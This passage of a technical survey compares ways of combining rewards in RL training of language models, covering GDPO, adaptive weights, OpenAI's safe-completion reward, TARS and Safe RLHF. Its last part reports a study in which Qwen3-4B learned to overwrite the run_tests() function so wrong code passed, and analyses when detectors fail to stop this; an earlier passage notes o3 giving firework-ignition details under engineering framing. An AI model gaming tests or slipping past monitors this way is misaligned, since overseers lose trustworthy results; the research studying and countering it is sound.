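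The table gives results on AIME problems. "Over limit" is the share of responses longer than 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Over limit before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

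GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, but all six trained models were less accurate on AIME than before training. The length limit made responses far shorter and lowered accuracy somewhat on the hardest problems.

GDPO produced fewer responses over the length limit than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, which covered three models and five benchmarks. It was more accurate in ten, tied in one and less accurate in four. In two of those four, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.9 percent with GDPO and 94.1 percent with GRPO on MATH, and 59.7 and 60.2 percent on olympiad problems. In the other two, Qwen3 scored 84.3 percent with GDPO and 85.2 percent with GRPO on AMC, and 51.9 and 52.4 percent on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions.

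### Granting the length reward only to correct answers

Liu and colleagues tried to protect correctness by lowering the weight on length to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for the 7-billion-parameter model. They also tried a conditioned length reward, a form of gating in which a response earns the length point only if its answer is correct.

| Response | Total with the plain length reward | Total with the conditioned reward |
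|---|---|---|
| Right, within the limit | 2 | 2 |
| Right, too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, within the limit | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, too long | 0 | 0 |

The conditioned reward scores every right answer above every wrong one, whereas the plain reward gives a short wrong answer the same score as a long right one. The conditioned reward also avoids training the policy to be brief when every answer in a group is wrong.

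The next table shows average accuracy across the five benchmarks, followed by the share of responses over the limit. Before training, these were 68.0 and 54.2 percent.

| Length weight | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 68.3 / 0.9 | 68.8 / 0.2 | 68.3 / 10.7 | 70.4 / 4.9 |
| 0.75 | 67.8 / 1.0 | 68.7 / 0.5 | 70.0 / 14.6 | 70.4 / 12.1 |
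| 0.5 | 68.7 / 0.9 | 68.6 / 0.5 | 70.4 / 17.1 | 70.8 / 12.3 |
| 0.25 | 68.8 / 2.1 | 69.3 / 1.6 | 70.6 / 20.2 | 71.2 / 13.8 |

Lowering the plain length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed little, and only 0.25 clearly made the model follow the length limit less closely. Under GRPO, the weight cancels out on any problem where all the responses are right or all are wrong, since only length then varies. GDPO preserves the weight, but on those problems the correctness reward doesn't counteract the length reward, so a lower weight probably just means that responses take longer to get under the limit.

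With the conditioned reward, changing the weight had more of the intended effect. Each cut in the weight raised the share of responses over the limit, and accuracy mostly rose too. At a weight of 0.5, GRPO reached 70.4 percent accuracy, the same as GDPO at full weight, so Liu and colleagues' claim that GRPO failed to turn the looser limit into meaningful gains in accuracy holds at a weight of 1.0 but not at 0.5. GDPO had far fewer responses over the limit, 4.9 percent against GRPO's 17.1. So the conditioned reward accounts for much of the gain in accuracy, and GDPO's main contribution was to achieve it with shorter responses.

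Conditioning doesn't remove the problem with small penalties. If all the responses in a group are correct and one is too long, GRPO still pushes the long one down at full strength, however small the penalty's weight.

Liu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to program, rewarding it for the share of tests passed and adding a conditioned length reward. The model passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more tests with GDPO than with GRPO on all four benchmarks. When they added a reward for code that runs without errors, the model passed about the same share of tests with either method, and GDPO led to fewer errors and fewer overlong responses on all four. On Codeforces, adding this reward reduced the share of GDPO programs with errors from 5.6 to 1.8 percent, but also reduced the share of tests passed from 71.2 to 69.4 percent.

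### Tests by other teams

Several groups have used GDPO or a very similar method. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to follow prompts faithfully and produce attractive pictures. Training on faithfulness alone raised that score by 6.8 percent but lowered PickScore, a measure of appeal, by 2.5 percent. Training on both with GDPO raised faithfulness by 10.5 percent and PickScore by 3.5 percent. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a search agent. In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) proposed the same normalisation of each reward under another name, for models that identify aircraft, flowers, cars and pets in photographs.

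Four teams compared GDPO with summed rewards while developing their own methods. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tool-calling experiment with a newer version of the test. *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from a different group based at Alibaba, used another tool-calling test and added a reward for longer reasoning. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested both tool calling and mathematics with a length limit. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics with a reward that favoured responses under about 1,000 tokens and fell to zero at 2,048.

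| Team's own method | Task and signals | Model | Summed reward | GDPO | Own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAW | Tool calling: correctness, format | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.6 | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| | | Qwen2.5 3B | 36.3 | 35.6 | 36.6 |
| GD²PO | Tool calling: correctness, length | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 51.5 | 50.9 | 53.0 |
| | | Qwen2.5 3B | 61.2 | 61.6 | 62.9 |
| | | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1 | 55.4 | 58.8 |
| | Tool calling: correctness, format, length | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47.8 | 55.3 | 56.0 |
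| | | Qwen2.5 3B | 60.4 | 60.5 | 61.0 |
| | | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 60.7 | 62.8 |
| DVAO | Tool calling: correctness, format | Qwen2.5 3B | 51.0 | 52.7 | 56.7 |
| | | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.4 | 60.1 | 63.0 |
| | Mathematics: correctness, length | Qwen3 4B | 39.0 | 13.4 | 42.2 |
| | | Qwen3 8B | 46.3 | 14.7 | 47.5 |
| SA-MRPO | Mathematics: correctness, length | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 33.2 | 42.6 | 49.9 |

(All figures are percentages correct. GD²PO has two versions, and the table shows the better one for each set of signals.)

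GDPO beat the summed reward in eight of these 13 comparisons. Many of the gaps are smaller than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 1 to 8 points in the GD²PO experiments. GDPO's clearest wins in those experiments came with three signals. Each team's own method came first in every row, as usually happens when a method's designers run the comparison.

GDPO's worst results come from the mathematics experiments of Jiang and colleagues. Its models stayed within the length limit at least 97.8 percent of the time, but their accuracy fell far below the 25.8 and 33.3 percent they scored before training. When the team normalised each reward separately without the batch step, the models scored 38.8 and 45.4 percent. The batch step therefore seems to have caused the drop, unless the two versions differed in some other way. However, some of NVIDIA's tool-calling runs failed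 to converge without that step.

### Adjusting the weights during training

GDPO's weights stay fixed, but policies learn some signals much sooner than others. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a model to judge other models' answers, reports that the format reward levelled off after about 50 steps while the other signals were still improving. The order depends on the task, and in tool calling He and colleagues found that correctness levelled off before format, after 25 to 30 steps. They argue that once a signal levels off, its remaining differences are mostly noise, which GDPO amplifies. In one of their examples, normalisation turns differences of 0.05 in a nearly constant reward into ±1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 from a real difference in the other reward, and two responses swap places in the ranking.

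*MO-GRPO* (2025) had already rescaled rewards by their variance so that one of them couldn't take over training. The 2026 methods go further and change the balance between signals as training proceeds:

- DVAO weights each signal by its standard deviation within the group.
- SAW weights each signal by its standard deviation divided by its mean, both measured over the whole batch.
- SA-MRPO, the method of Wang, Chen and colleagues, multiplies each weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$. Here $s$ is the signal's average as a fraction of its possible range, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the weight shrinks as the policy masters the signal.
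- GD²PO keeps the weights fixed but drops responses whose normalised signals disagree. The stricter version drops any response with one positive and one negative signal. It then scales the prompt's update by the share of responses left.

The group in which only B lacks the right format shows how much these rules differ. The figures assume equal starting weights, a batch that looks like this group, $\gamma=1$ and the stricter version of GD²PO. They omit the final batch normalisation, so they are comparable only within a row.

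| Method | A: right, tagged | B: right, no tags | C and D: wrong, tagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| GDPO | +1.58 | −0.73 | −0.42 |
| DVAO | +0.80 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| SAW with GDPO | +1.69 | 0 | −0.85 |
| SA-MRPO | +0.64 | +0.07 | −0.36 |
| GD²PO | +0.39 | dropped | dropped |

SAW and SA-MRPO move B's right answer back above the wrong ones. DVAO brings back the tie, and a line of algebra explains why. Multiplying a normalised signal by its own standard deviation undoes the normalisation, which leaves

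$$A_i^{\text{DVAO}}=\frac{\sum_k w_k(s_{k,i}-\mu_k)}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k}.$$

DVAO's numerator is the summed reward minus its mean, as in GRPO. DVAO therefore can't distinguish responses with equal totals, and when only one signal varies, that signal's weight cancels again. DVAO changes only the divisor, which makes updates smaller when the signals conflict. Yet it beat GDPO every time in its developers' experiments, so the lost information can't have been the main obstacle there. In tests by Wang, Chen and colleagues, DVAO scored 40.0 percent and GDPO scored 42.6 percent.

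Some of the other reported gains come partly from a looser length limit. SA-MRPO scored 49.9 percent with responses averaging 856 tokens, compared with 487 for GDPO. At almost the same length, SAW scored 47.4. The untrained model scored 47.8 but used 2,212 tokens. In separate experiments, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. It also had more overlong responses in ten of them, though never more than 1.7 percent.

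Adaptive weights can add little training time. SAW added less than 3 percent to the time per training step, while an earlier method that compares the rewards' gradients added about 160 to 190 percent. Designers can also limit which weights change. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a system that suggests edits to images. The system normalises five signals separately, but only the weights for length and diversity change during training.

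Shrinking the weight of a nearly satisfied signal makes sense for format but is risky for safety. Suppose a safety detector passes 99 percent of responses while half the answers are correct. With $\gamma=0.75$, the setting Wang, Chen and colleagues used in the comparison above, the weight falls to 0.03 for safety and 0.59 for correctness. In a group of eight with four correct answers and one flag, a correct but flagged response would get an advantage of about +0.51, so training would encourage it. With fixed equal weights, GDPO would give it −1.65. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not require a satisfied signal to stay satisfied.

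Fixed weights don't guarantee safety either. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training agents to act as caregivers, points out that a response with a safety violation can still get a positive advantage under GDPO if its other scores are high enough. OpenAI's safe-completion training multiplies the scores, so a safety score of zero makes the whole reward zero.

All these methods, including *CorrGRPO* (2026), which bases its normalisation on the correlations between rewards, still give every token in a response the same advantage. Response B contains correct reasoning, which training should encourage, but is missing tags, which training should discourage. GDPO computes advantages of +1 for correctness and −1.73 for format, then applies their sum, −0.73, to the whole response, including the reasoning that led to the right answer. Token-level successors keep the two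 values separate and apply each to the relevant tokens.

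## OpenAI's safe-completion training

In a weighted sum, a high helpfulness score can make up for a safety violation. OpenAI avoided this in GPT-5's safety training by multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score, so a clear violation reduces the reward to zero. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes the method and compares it with OpenAI's earlier refusal training. Other developers multiply the reward by a format check, or keep the sum and adjust the penalty weight during training.

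### Scoring the answer instead of the request

OpenAI had trained o3, an earlier reasoning model, to judge from the request whether to comply or refuse. This worked on openly malicious requests but made o3 sensitive to wording. For example, o3 gave full electrical specifications for igniting a firework charge from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the user asked for them more bluntly.

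Safe-completion training scores the answer instead. Two reward models read the prompt and the final response, but not the chain of thought. One gives a safety score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 for following OpenAI's written policy on that category of request. A compliant response gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. The other gives a helpfulness score $h_i$, also between 0 and 1. A response can earn it directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. The reward is

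$$r_i=h_i\,s_i.$$

### Adding and multiplying compared

Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars with keyless entry, and the policy writes four responses. The table compares the product with a weighted sum, $h-w(1-s)$, where $w$ is the penalty for a complete violation.

| Invented response | $h$ | $s$ | Sum, $w=0.3$ | Sum, $w=1$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: explains the risk and how to prevent it | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
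| B: gives working theft instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| C: refuses and adds nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D: gives a safe but partial overview | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A complete violation scores higher than a safe response whenever its helpfulness score is more than $w$ higher. With a penalty of $w = 0.3$, B scores higher than both C and D. Group normalisation then gives B an advantage of +0.42, so training would make the theft instructions more likely. If the reward is the product instead, B's advantage is −1.09.

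A larger penalty would also correct the order. Because $h$ can't exceed 1, a penalty of 1 is enough to keep every complete violation from outscoring a safe response. Multiplying is actually the milder of these two rules, since

$$hs=\big[h-(1-s)\big]+(1-h)(1-s),$$

and the last term is never negative.

The two rules differ most when every response in a group is unsafe. Suppose all four responses have $s=0$ and their helpfulness scores are 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Under the sum, the penalty is the same for all of them and cancels, which leaves advantages of +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Training would teach the policy to write harmful answers that are more helpful. Under the product, all four rewards are zero, so the group produces no update.

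But a group that produces no update doesn't make the policy safer either. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained reasoning models on harmful prompts with a yes/no safety reward. Half of their eight-response groups were entirely unsafe, about the rate expected for a prompt that the model answers safely 8 percent of the time ($0.92^8=0.51$). GDPO didn't help, leaving an average failure rate of 16.1 percent across four safety tests, compared with 15.5 percent for ordinary GRPO. OpenAI's graded score can still produce an update from an entirely unsafe group if some violations are milder than others.

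The product also barely separates a bare refusal from a violation. C scores only 0.1 more than B, and a refusal with no helpfulness would tie with B. Credit for indirect help is therefore important, because it gives the policy a way to decline that earns more reward. Another weakness is that the product can score a minor violation above a safe response if the violation is useful enough. A response with $h=1$ and $s=0.7$ scores 0.7, which is more than D's safe overview scores.

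### When the safety grader is wrong

If the safety grader misses a violation, the response keeps its full helpfulness score. Suppose the grader catches 80 percent of violations and gives the rest a safety score of 1. The theft instructions then earn 0.2 on average, more than the bare refusal. If the reward were a sum, the designer could compensate by raising the penalty to 2, which would lower the instructions' average to −0.6, but a product can't fall below zero.

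Misses may also follow a pattern that a policy can exploit. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial safety judge that outputs the probability that a response is harmful. It confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one. They then used the judge in GRPO training and measured, with a second safety model, how much harm it confidently passed. This amount fell in all 11 runs where the reward was one minus the probability of harm, significantly in seven. It rose in both runs where they rounded the judge's output to 0 or 1. A graded safety score therefore seems less open to exploitation than a flag, although these runs did not multiply safety by helpfulness.

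*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* provides similar evidence about length. When the task reward is either 0 or 1, multiplying it by a length factor is equivalent to applying a length penalty only to successful responses. With continuous rewards, multiplying by the length factor shortened responses without lowering the task reward. Applying the penalty only above a fixed reward threshold did worse and made responses too short.

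### OpenAI's experiments

OpenAI compared two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, one model had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training. Both had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same data for the rest of their training, in a set-up like o4-mini's. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides their safety training.

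The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, malicious or dual-use (the answer could serve legitimate or harmful ends). Automatic graders labelled each response safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and made little difference on the others, though safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity. Helpfulness rose a little on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. On the helpfulness scale, a bare refusal gets 1, safety advice gets 2 and useful alternatives get 3, so much of the gain on malicious prompts may come from adding advice to refusals. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts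 and 10 on malicious ones.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Model | Responses judged safe | Comparisons judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. In the controlled pair, the share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower with safe-completion training. GPT-5 Thinking's share was half of o3's.

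The remaining violations were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automatic grader rated 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's. The controlled models were equally safe on these prompts, but the one with safe-completion training scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

### The formula and the fine-tuning data

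These results don't isolate the effect of multiplying, because OpenAI also changed the examples the model learned to imitate before reinforcement learning. To create them, it gave a reasoning model the safety policy and told it to choose between a full answer, a safe partial answer and a refusal with alternatives. In refusal training, the only choices had been to comply or refuse. A judge model filtered out unsafe answers from the new examples.

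The two models in the controlled comparison therefore differ in their training examples as well as their reward. The new reward also combines a graded safety score, credit for indirect help, and multiplication of the helpfulness score $h$ by the safety score $s$. OpenAI reports no run that changed only the formula, such as by replacing $hs$ with $h-(1-s)$. The experiments are good evidence for the method as a whole, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from multiplying the scores.

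The examples and the reward probably depend on each other. The product can reinforce a safe partial answer only if the policy sometimes writes one, which the examples teach it to do. Chen and colleagues tested a related remedy for groups in which every response is unsafe. During GRPO, they also trained the model to imitate a safe reference response to each harmful prompt, which raised the share of safe responses to such prompts from 24 to 50 percent. Examples alone may not be enough, though. In OpenAI's rule-based reward runs, the imitated refusal style disappeared during PPO.

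### TARS: multiplying by a format check

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, used multiplication differently. Their method, TARS, trains a model to reason about safety before it answers. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, briefly trained it on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, and then used GRPO with the reward

$$r=r_{\text{format}}\times\begin{cases}r_{\text{safety}}, & \text{for harmful prompts}\\ r_{\text{task}}, & \text{for harmless prompts.}\end{cases}$$

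The format reward is 1 if the tags around the reasoning appear in the right order and 0 otherwise. A moderation service scores the answer for several kinds of harm, and the safety reward is 1 if the highest score is below 0.1 and 1 minus that score otherwise. The task reward is the score from a general model of human preferences, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

TARS rewards each response for either safety or helpfulness, depending on whether the researchers labeled the prompt harmful or harmless in advance, so it never multiplies the two. A bare refusal of a harmful request can therefore earn full reward, whereas OpenAI's formula would give it little.

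When Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts with the safety reward, the reward quickly levelled off and the responses became much shorter. The model even declined to explain how to shoot a goal in football. They tried either mixing in harmless prompts scored with a separate task reward or also scoring the harmful prompts with the general preference model. Both remedies gave about the same trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions. With the first, however, they could move further along that trade-off by changing the proportion of harmful prompts, especially towards safer models that refuse more.

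The format check didn't guarantee that the model would follow the format under attack. GCG is an attack that uses the model's own gradients to find text that makes it comply. Under GCG, only 69 percent of the TARS model's responses contained the tag that ends the reasoning, compared with 92 percent for a model trained on fixed examples. The TARS model still resisted 84 percent of the attacks that broke its format.

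Later projects have combined the same parts in other ways. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) multiplies a judge's score by a format reward that is 1 only if the tags are intact and the text is coherent, and uses this formula with both PPO and GRPO. Chen and colleagues also multiply by a format check. For harmless prompts, their reward is the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, helpfulness and honesty scores, so a safe but useless answer can't score well. In one test, their model refused 1.2 percent of safe prompts with separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, and 7.8 percent without them.

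### Safe RLHF: a penalty weight that adjusts itself

The main alternative to multiplying is constrained optimisation, in which the designer sets a limit on harm and training finds the penalty needed to meet it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained two models on human judgments. The reward model $R$ scores helpfulness. The cost model $C$ gives positive numbers to harmful responses and negative numbers to harmless ones. The goal is to

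$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C=\mathbb{E}[C]+d\le 0,$$

where a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. In effect, the policy is trained on $R-\lambda C$, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ changes after each step:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment, and a moving average of recent costs estimates $J_C$. The weight $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. With $\alpha=0.04$, $\lambda=1$ and an average cost 2 points over the limit, the weight grows by about 8 percent in one step. At $\lambda=0.01$, the same excess raises it by only 0.08 percent, so a penalty weight close to zero recovers slowly.

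At any step, the reward is still a weighted sum, so a helpful response that violates the safety rules can score higher than a refusal. The limit also applies only to the average cost. One response with a cost of 9 and nine with a cost of −1 average to zero, which satisfies the limit when $d=0$.

Dai and colleagues applied the method in three rounds to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. Human raters judged 53.08 percent of its responses harmful before training and 2.45 percent afterwards. Each round also used new human judgments, and the last two added prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers, so the adjustable weight doesn't explain all of the improvement. Dai and colleagues tested the weight more directly by comparing the first round with training that used seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved results on one goal but worsened them on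 the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the adjustable weight still did better in GPT-4's comparisons.

Safe RLHF also doesn't identify where in a response the harm occurs. Its cost model scores the whole response, and that score is applied at the last token, with zero cost at every earlier token. PPO computes separate advantages for reward and cost, so a critic may learn from these scores where harm becomes likely.

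Later work has changed the limit or the learning algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF can't guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. Its own method requires the model to meet the limit with high probability, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds an adjustable weight to GRPO for each constraint. If training normalises the combined reward, $\lambda$ can cancel within a group just as a fixed weight does.

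### Comparisons from 2026

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of combining two rewards under GRPO. In one experiment, responses to mathematics problems earned one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. A second experiment replaced the length reward with a reward for any negative final answer, to imitate a flawed grader. Only about 5 percent of the correct answers were negative. The table shows the share of problems that a model solved in at least one of four attempts.

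| Rule | Brevity, Qwen3 1.7B | Brevity, Qwen3 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Equal sum | 13.8% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2% | 21.3% | 4.0% | 61.6% |
| Product | 14.2% | 21.9% | 38.7% | 5.1% |
| Adjustable weight | 14.0% | 22.2% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| One-way gate | 45.3% | 58.1% | 49.4% | 63.2% |

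(Li and colleagues take the smaller of the two rewards, which equals their product when both are 0 or 1. Their adjustable weight comes from a different method than Safe RLHF.)

The product failed on brevity because it gives a long correct solution no reward, the same as a wrong one. A bare guess is occasionally right and then earns the full reward, so both models learned to answer in about nine tokens. For the larger model, this raised the share of responses that were both short and correct from 0.3 to 20.5 percent. The one-way gate reached 33.2 percent, so training on the product did worse even on the measure that the product rewards.

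With the setting Li and colleagues used, the one-way gate for brevity equals half of NVIDIA's conditioned length reward, so a long correct answer still earns 0.5. The gate shortened responses by 33 and 44 percent compared with training on correctness alone.

There is less evidence on safety tasks. *SafeCap* (2026), which trains models that read images, compares its own objective with a plain weighted sum of usefulness and risk. Training with the weighted sum led to more refusals on all four safety benchmarks, for example 63.4 percent against 55.2 percent on FigStep. Some of the weighted sum's gain in safety may therefore come from refusing more often.

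A one-way gate for safety would score the car-theft responses by $s(1+h)/2$. The bare refusal would get 0.55 and the theft instructions 0, compared with 0.1 and 0 under OpenAI's product. But the safe partial answer would get 0.8, so its lead over the refusal would shrink from 0.5 to 0.25. OpenAI's product separates refusals from violations by a smaller margin, but gives the policy a stronger incentive to help where it safely can.

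## Penalties for flagged cheating in a coding task

A violation that the detector misses keeps its reward, whether the designer subtracts a safety penalty or multiplies by a safety score. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, measured how much such errors matter in a coding task where a small model could cheat. They compared penalizing flagged responses with leaving them out of the update, for each of five detectors of different quality.

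### A test function the model could replace

The model was Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and the problems were medium and hard exercises from the programming site LeetCode. Each prompt mentioned that the function `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution. If the model's response defined its own function with that name, that function replaced the real one, and a wrong solution passed as long as the replacement raised no error. The prompt did not describe this loophole. Passing the tests earned 3 points, and putting Python code in the required format earned 0.5.

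The researchers counted a response as cheating only if it passed its own test function and failed the real tests, so a correct answer that also replaced the tests was not treated as cheating.

Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09 percent of its responses. The researchers then trained it with GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 responses to each of 16 problems per step. Without a detector, the model learned to cheat in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps. On new problems, where the test function had a different name, the trained models cheated 79 percent of the time. In another 14 percent, they answered correctly but still replaced the tests.

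### Five detectors

The perfect detector ran the real tests and applied the definition of cheating exactly. Two weaker detectors used the same verdicts, but with 10 percent flipped at random in one and 30 percent in the other. The fourth was a probe that read the model's activations and had been trained on cheating and honest solutions to other problems. The fifth was a judge, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which read the problem and the response and answered 1 or 0.

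The penalty was 3 points, the same as the reward for passing the tests. The removal method excluded flagged responses from the group's mean and standard deviation as well as from the update. The researchers ran each combination three times, for 30 runs in all. They measured coding accuracy on new problems without the loophole. The untrained model solved about 12 percent of these problems.

| Detector | Correct verdicts in training | Cheating with the penalty | Cheating with removal | Coding accuracy |
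|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | About 0% | 0.9% | Above a model trained without the loophole, with either method |
| 10% of labels flipped | 90% | 15%; one run of three learned to cheat | More than with the penalty | Lower, especially with the penalty |
| 30% of labels flipped | 70% | No run above 20% | More than with the penalty | Lower, especially with the penalty |
| Probe | 80% with the penalty | 0% | One run of three learned to cheat | Above the judge's |
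| Judge | About 50% | No run above 20% | Two runs of three learned to cheat | Well below the perfect detector's and the probe's |

The averages describe individual runs poorly because most runs ended with either almost no cheating or 40 to 60 percent. The 15 percent average in the second row probably comes from one run near 45 percent and two near zero. Across all detectors, cheating ended above 20 percent in one of the 15 penalty runs and four of the 15 removal runs. If the two methods were equally effective, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about a third of the time.

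The evidence on coding accuracy is stronger. More accurate detectors led to higher coding accuracy, with a correlation of 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for removal. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with removal solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties (95 percent interval 0.3 to 4.3).

The researchers were surprised that the perfect detector led to better coding than training without the loophole, and they could not explain it. Their significance test compared scores problem by problem after averaging the three runs, so it doesn't account for how much the runs varied.

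A workshop paper on the same project, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), reported that the best methods matched training without the loophole, with no significant increase in cheating. But after a larger study with ten 400-step runs per condition, the team concluded in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) that no method fully prevented cheating without some loss of performance.

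### Why removal doesn't discourage cheating

Suppose that a group of 16 contains three right answers, four cheats and nine honest failures, and that the detector is perfect. The penalty brings a cheat's reward down from 3.5 to 0.5, the same as an honest failure's. These are the advantages:

| Response | No detector | Penalty | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1.13 | +2.08 | +1.73 |
| Cheat | +1.13 | −0.48 | No update |
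| Honest failure | −0.88 | −0.48 | −0.58 |

The penalty makes cheating less likely, whereas removal only stops these four responses from making it more likely. (Even the penalty does nothing in a group with no right answers, because every response then scores 0.5.)

Now suppose that one of the three right answers also replaces the test function. The detector doesn't flag it, because the answer is right. With removal, the code that replaces the tests gets an advantage of +1.73 from this response, and no other response offsets it. With the penalty, the same code gets +2.08 from this response and −0.48 from each of the four cheats, so the total is close to zero.

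The researchers observed this problem in training. Removal took out every response that met the definition of cheating, but the model replaced the tests more and more often in the remaining responses, and a little real cheating followed. In the larger study, cheating took over in four of the ten runs that used removal with the perfect detector. The detector was perfect only for a narrow definition of cheating, and the model learned the part of the behaviour that the definition left out.

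Removal is also more sensitive to missed cheats than a penalty is. A missed cheat scores 3.5, the same as a right answer, so training reinforces it. The designer can outweigh this effect by raising the penalty on caught cheats. Removed cheats contribute nothing, so training still pushes the model towards cheating if the detector's recall is below 100 percent.

False alarms make this worse by removing honest responses from the batch. In one run that removed responses flagged by the probe, the share removed rose above half. Most of the remaining responses were then cheats the probe had missed, and cheating became the dominant behavior.

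### When cheating still pays

Let $g$ be what a response gains by cheating, $P$ the penalty, $r$ the detector's recall and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of honest responses it flags. Both kinds of response also earn a basic reward $b$, which is 0.5 here for the format. On average,

$$\text{cheating earns } b+g-rP,\qquad \text{an honest failure earns } b-fP.$$

The difference is $g-P(r-f)$, so cheating pays better than failing honestly whenever

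$$g>P(r-f).$$

False alarms weaken the penalty because they also lower the reward for honest responses. If 10 percent of labels are flipped, the flag catches 90 percent of cheating ($r=0.9$) and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest responses ($f=0.1$). With the task reward and the penalty both equal to 1, cheating earns $1-0.8=0.2$ more than an honest failure on average, or 0.6 on the experiment's scale of 3 points.

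*Steering RL Training* gives a smaller gap, 0.8 for cheating against 0.5 for an honest failure. This calculation leaves out false alarms on honest failures, which lower the 0.5 to 0.2.

If an honest attempt solves the problem with probability $c$, this adds $cg$ to its expected reward, and cheating has the higher expected reward if $(1-c)g>P(r-f)$.

| Labels flipped | $r-f$ | Penalty at which cheating and honest failure tie | Cheating pays, with $P=g$, on problems solved less than |
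|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 × task reward | Never |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.25 × task reward | 20% of the time |
| 30% | 0.4 | 2.5 × task reward | 60% of the time |
| 50% | 0 | No penalty is large enough | 100% of the time |

Wong and colleagues calculate that, with 10 percent of labels flipped, cheating earns an average reward of 0.8 over all problems and an honest attempt about 1.25, assuming the model solves 35 percent of them. But GRPO compares responses to the same problem, so the model still has an incentive to cheat on problems it can hardly ever solve.

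### Testing the rule against the runs

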